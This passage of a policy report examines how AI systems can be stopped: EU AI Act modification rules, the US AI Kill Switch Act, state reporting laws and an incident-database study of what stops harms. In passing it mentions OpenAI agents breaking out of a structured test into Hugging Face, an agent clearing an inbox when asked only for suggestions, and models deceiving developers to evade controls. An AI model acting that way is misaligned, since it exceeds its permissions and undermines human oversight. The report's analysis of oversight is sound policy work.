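| A calendar tool that the provider described and assessed in advance | No, because the provider planned for it |
| An unplanned subagent on another machine, which the stop button does not reach | Yes, because the system no longer complies with Article 14 |
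| An unplanned subagent that the stop button does reach | Not because of the stop, though the subagent could affect accuracy or another requirement |
| A tool that lets the agent reject applicants, when the provider assessed it only for ranking them | Yes, because its purpose has changed |
| The employer archives the channel that receives the agent's alerts | Probably not, because the AI system itself has not changed |

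The second and third rows describe the same change and differ only in its effect on the stop. Someone has to start the subagent and press stop to find out which row applies. If a company skips this test, it will tend to assume that the stop still works and that it doesn't need a new assessment. Under this definition, a broken stop path therefore leads to a new assessment only if the company already tests for one.

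The last row shows a wider gap. Two of the five changes that disabled the refund agent's stop path were to a chat channel and a company login. Neither would count as modifying the agent, but either could prevent a person from stopping it.

The definition also gives providers a reason to describe planned changes broadly. A provider whose original assessment covers "additional tools and subagents" could argue that it foresaw almost any addition. Regulators could limit this by accepting a change as planned only if the assessment also states how the provider will test the stop function after the change.

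If the employer substantially modifies the system, it takes over the provider's duties for that system. The original provider must then give the employer information, technical access and other help, but Perez notes that the Act directs this help mainly at the conformity assessment, not at stopping the system. Responsibility can therefore pass to a company that is less able to halt the system than the one that built it.

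### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no federal law on stopping a running AI system. The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. Its duties would fall on companies that offer such systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

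The department would require the companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system down or switching to an earlier version.

The word "maintain" suggests that the capability must work at all times, not just when it is first built. But the bill doesn't require companies to test it, and the government would audit it only after ordering a company to act and the company confirming that it had. The department could add a testing requirement when it issues new rules each year, but it doesn't have to.

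Another clause weakens the duty by providing that a technical defect is not a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. If a company's stop control had been broken for a year and the company found the fault only in an emergency, it would commit no violation as long as it repaired the control within 30 days. It might even escape the penalty of up to $20 million a day for failing to carry out a government order. The clause is reasonable for small faults that companies find through their own tests, and limiting it to those faults would give companies a reason to look for them.

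The bill might not have covered the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, although supporters cite the incident as a reason to pass it. Its definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they broke into Hugging Face. A court might decide that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents left the test environment. The bill is also aimed at systems available to others, whereas OpenAI used the model that did most of the damage only internally. The text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, so its drafters were probably not thinking of this case.

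Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill by the end of the year, according to CNBC's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The bill had gone to a House subcommittee, but Congress had not passed it by early October. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that lawmakers had not agreed on any federal framework for AI.

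A second House bill from July would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits (Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026)). The Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors. If the audits tested the shutdown mechanism, this bill could do more than the Kill Switch Act to keep it working, because auditors could find faults before an emergency.

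### State laws and voluntary guidance

State laws mostly deal with reporting. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain critical incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. New York's RAISE Act imposes the same requirement from January 2027. Neither law lets the office that receives the reports interrupt a model. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and every version of it under their control.

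Voluntary guidance covers stopping an AI system more often than the law does, but usually in only a sentence or two. The Perez survey includes the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, which calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system to be "in place and applied". The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 suggests a rollback plan and support for turning features off. Microsoft's internal standard from 2022 is more useful because it requires developers to describe how long a rollback or feature shutdown takes to reach every endpoint. A team can compare that time with the result of a drill, but the standard requires only the description, which can go out of date.

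The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit the companies to delaying or withholding models under some conditions, but none provides for halting a model that is already running. OpenAI's Control Room, introduced in November, can halt one, so a company's practice may go beyond its published commitments.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptibility as one of ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including Summer Yue, whose inbox OpenClaw cleared. The report groups interruptibility with human oversight under operation and monitoring, rather than under design and development. This is helpful because it treats the ability to stop an agent as something to maintain while the agent is in use.

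The report divides responsibility for agents among developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and concludes that no single actor can make agents safe. For example, the developer of the refund agent's model could stop it from answering, and the cloud company could shut down the machines, but only the retailer would know about the retry queue. Companies that share responsibility need to divide the tasks in writing, or each may assume that another is testing the stop. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on technical access and assistance. They could use the same contract to set who tests the stop and how often.

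### What stopped harmful AI systems in practice

New laws could focus on the ability to stop AI systems or on the authority to stop them, and the better choice depends partly on which has been missing. Perez studied this using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026, and Perez used 80 of them to develop the method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm and resolved the models' disagreements under fixed rules.

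No stop occurred in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80%. In the other 241, the most common kind of stop was a private decision, with 76 cases. One was Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016 after it began posting racist messages. Government bodies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud companies cut off 34 systems. Only 32 stops were technical cut-offs inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch.

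Of the 972 incidents in which nobody stopped the system, 632 could have been stopped if something missing had been in place. In 506 of these it was legal or institutional authority, and in 126 it was technology. Authority was missing in 92% of cases of economic harm, 90% of cases of societal harm and 83% of cases of informational harm, but only 20% of cases of physical harm. In the remaining 340 incidents, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't.

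The table divides the incidents by how independently the system acted. The fourth column is calculated from the study's other figures.

| System | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but not used | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not an agent | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agent | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

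In 47 cases involving agents, a stop was available but nobody used it. In 35, something needed to stop the agent was missing, mostly the technology, which is the finding Perez emphasises. If these figures are right, building more stop controls for agents would address only part of the problem.

The figures for agents are the least certain in the study. Perez counts self-driving cars and patrolling robots as agents, and only six of the 30 cases of missing technology involved software agents. The two models also agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it.

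The database is biased too, because it contains only reported incidents, and an agent that someone stops before it does damage is unlikely to make the news. The true share of faults that people stop is therefore probably higher than 20%. The study also defines a stop strictly. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall and continued its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the study does not count this as a stop because the collision was already over.

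Using language models made it possible to classify every incident twice, but both models could make the same mistakes. They agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Agreement on feasibility was fairly weak after allowing for chance (a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Perez also re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification of five.

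The finding that authority was missing more often than technology depends partly on a coding rule. Perez classified cases involving deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps because they mainly lacked a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. A reader who thinks such content is technically impossible to screen reliably would classify many of these cases as technical gaps.

The study cannot show how often working stop controls later break. The coders would count such a control as missing technology if they knew about the fault, but press reports seldom mention that a stop button used to work. Measuring this would require the database to record when someone last tested the control and what had changed since.

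### Who should hold the switch

Supporters of a government power to stop AI systems argue that a company may be unable or unwilling to act in time. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes the power as covering any system that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill itself is narrower, because the department must first determine that an incident has occurred. Under either version, officials must learn of the problem before they can order a stop. OpenAI began halting its agents within hours of the alert on 19 July, so a government order would probably not have stopped them much sooner, though a tested tool for halting them might have.

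The strongest evidence about the downsides of a government stop comes from June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using it and a more restricted model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a known way to bypass the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that other public models had similar abilities. It restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after training a filter to block the bypass.

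Perez uses the case to show that being able to stop a system does not settle who should decide to stop it or on what evidence. The order was an export control, which was not designed for stopping AI. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a legal process "grounded in technical facts". For companies whose agents depended on these models, the order had the same effect as an outage of more than two weeks. Operators therefore need a fallback for legal shutdowns as well as technical ones.

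The Kill Switch Act would make the authority clearer, but the power would be broad. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this could cover an agent that clears an inbox when asked only for suggestions, if the underlying model were large enough. Orders would have to be proportionate, and the department would have to report each one to Congress. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. The company could also appeal to a federal court.

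Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would give the government neither direct access to companies' servers nor a universal switch. The company would carry out a shutdown order itself, so someone who broke into a government system could not use it to shut down the company's AI directly. A forged order is still a danger, particularly if staff have to act quickly, and the bill doesn't say how a company should check that an order is genuine. A drill could test this check by sending staff both a valid order and a false one.

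Perez proposes tighter limits, under which an emergency order would have to give its reasons, identify the activity to stop, expire after a short period unless renewed, and state the conditions for restarting. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and no rule on restarting, so a company could comply within an hour and then wait indefinitely for permission to resume. Perez would also have every company involved agree on a stopping plan before deployment, because an order to one of them may leave the others' parts of the system running.

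Legislators can require companies to keep their stop paths working before settling this dispute. A law could require companies to run a test after any change that affects who can stop an agent or what the stop reaches, and have an independent auditor check the records. It wouldn't have to give officials the power to order a stop. Companies that oppose that power would have less reason to object, and a government that later obtained it would need the same working controls to use it.
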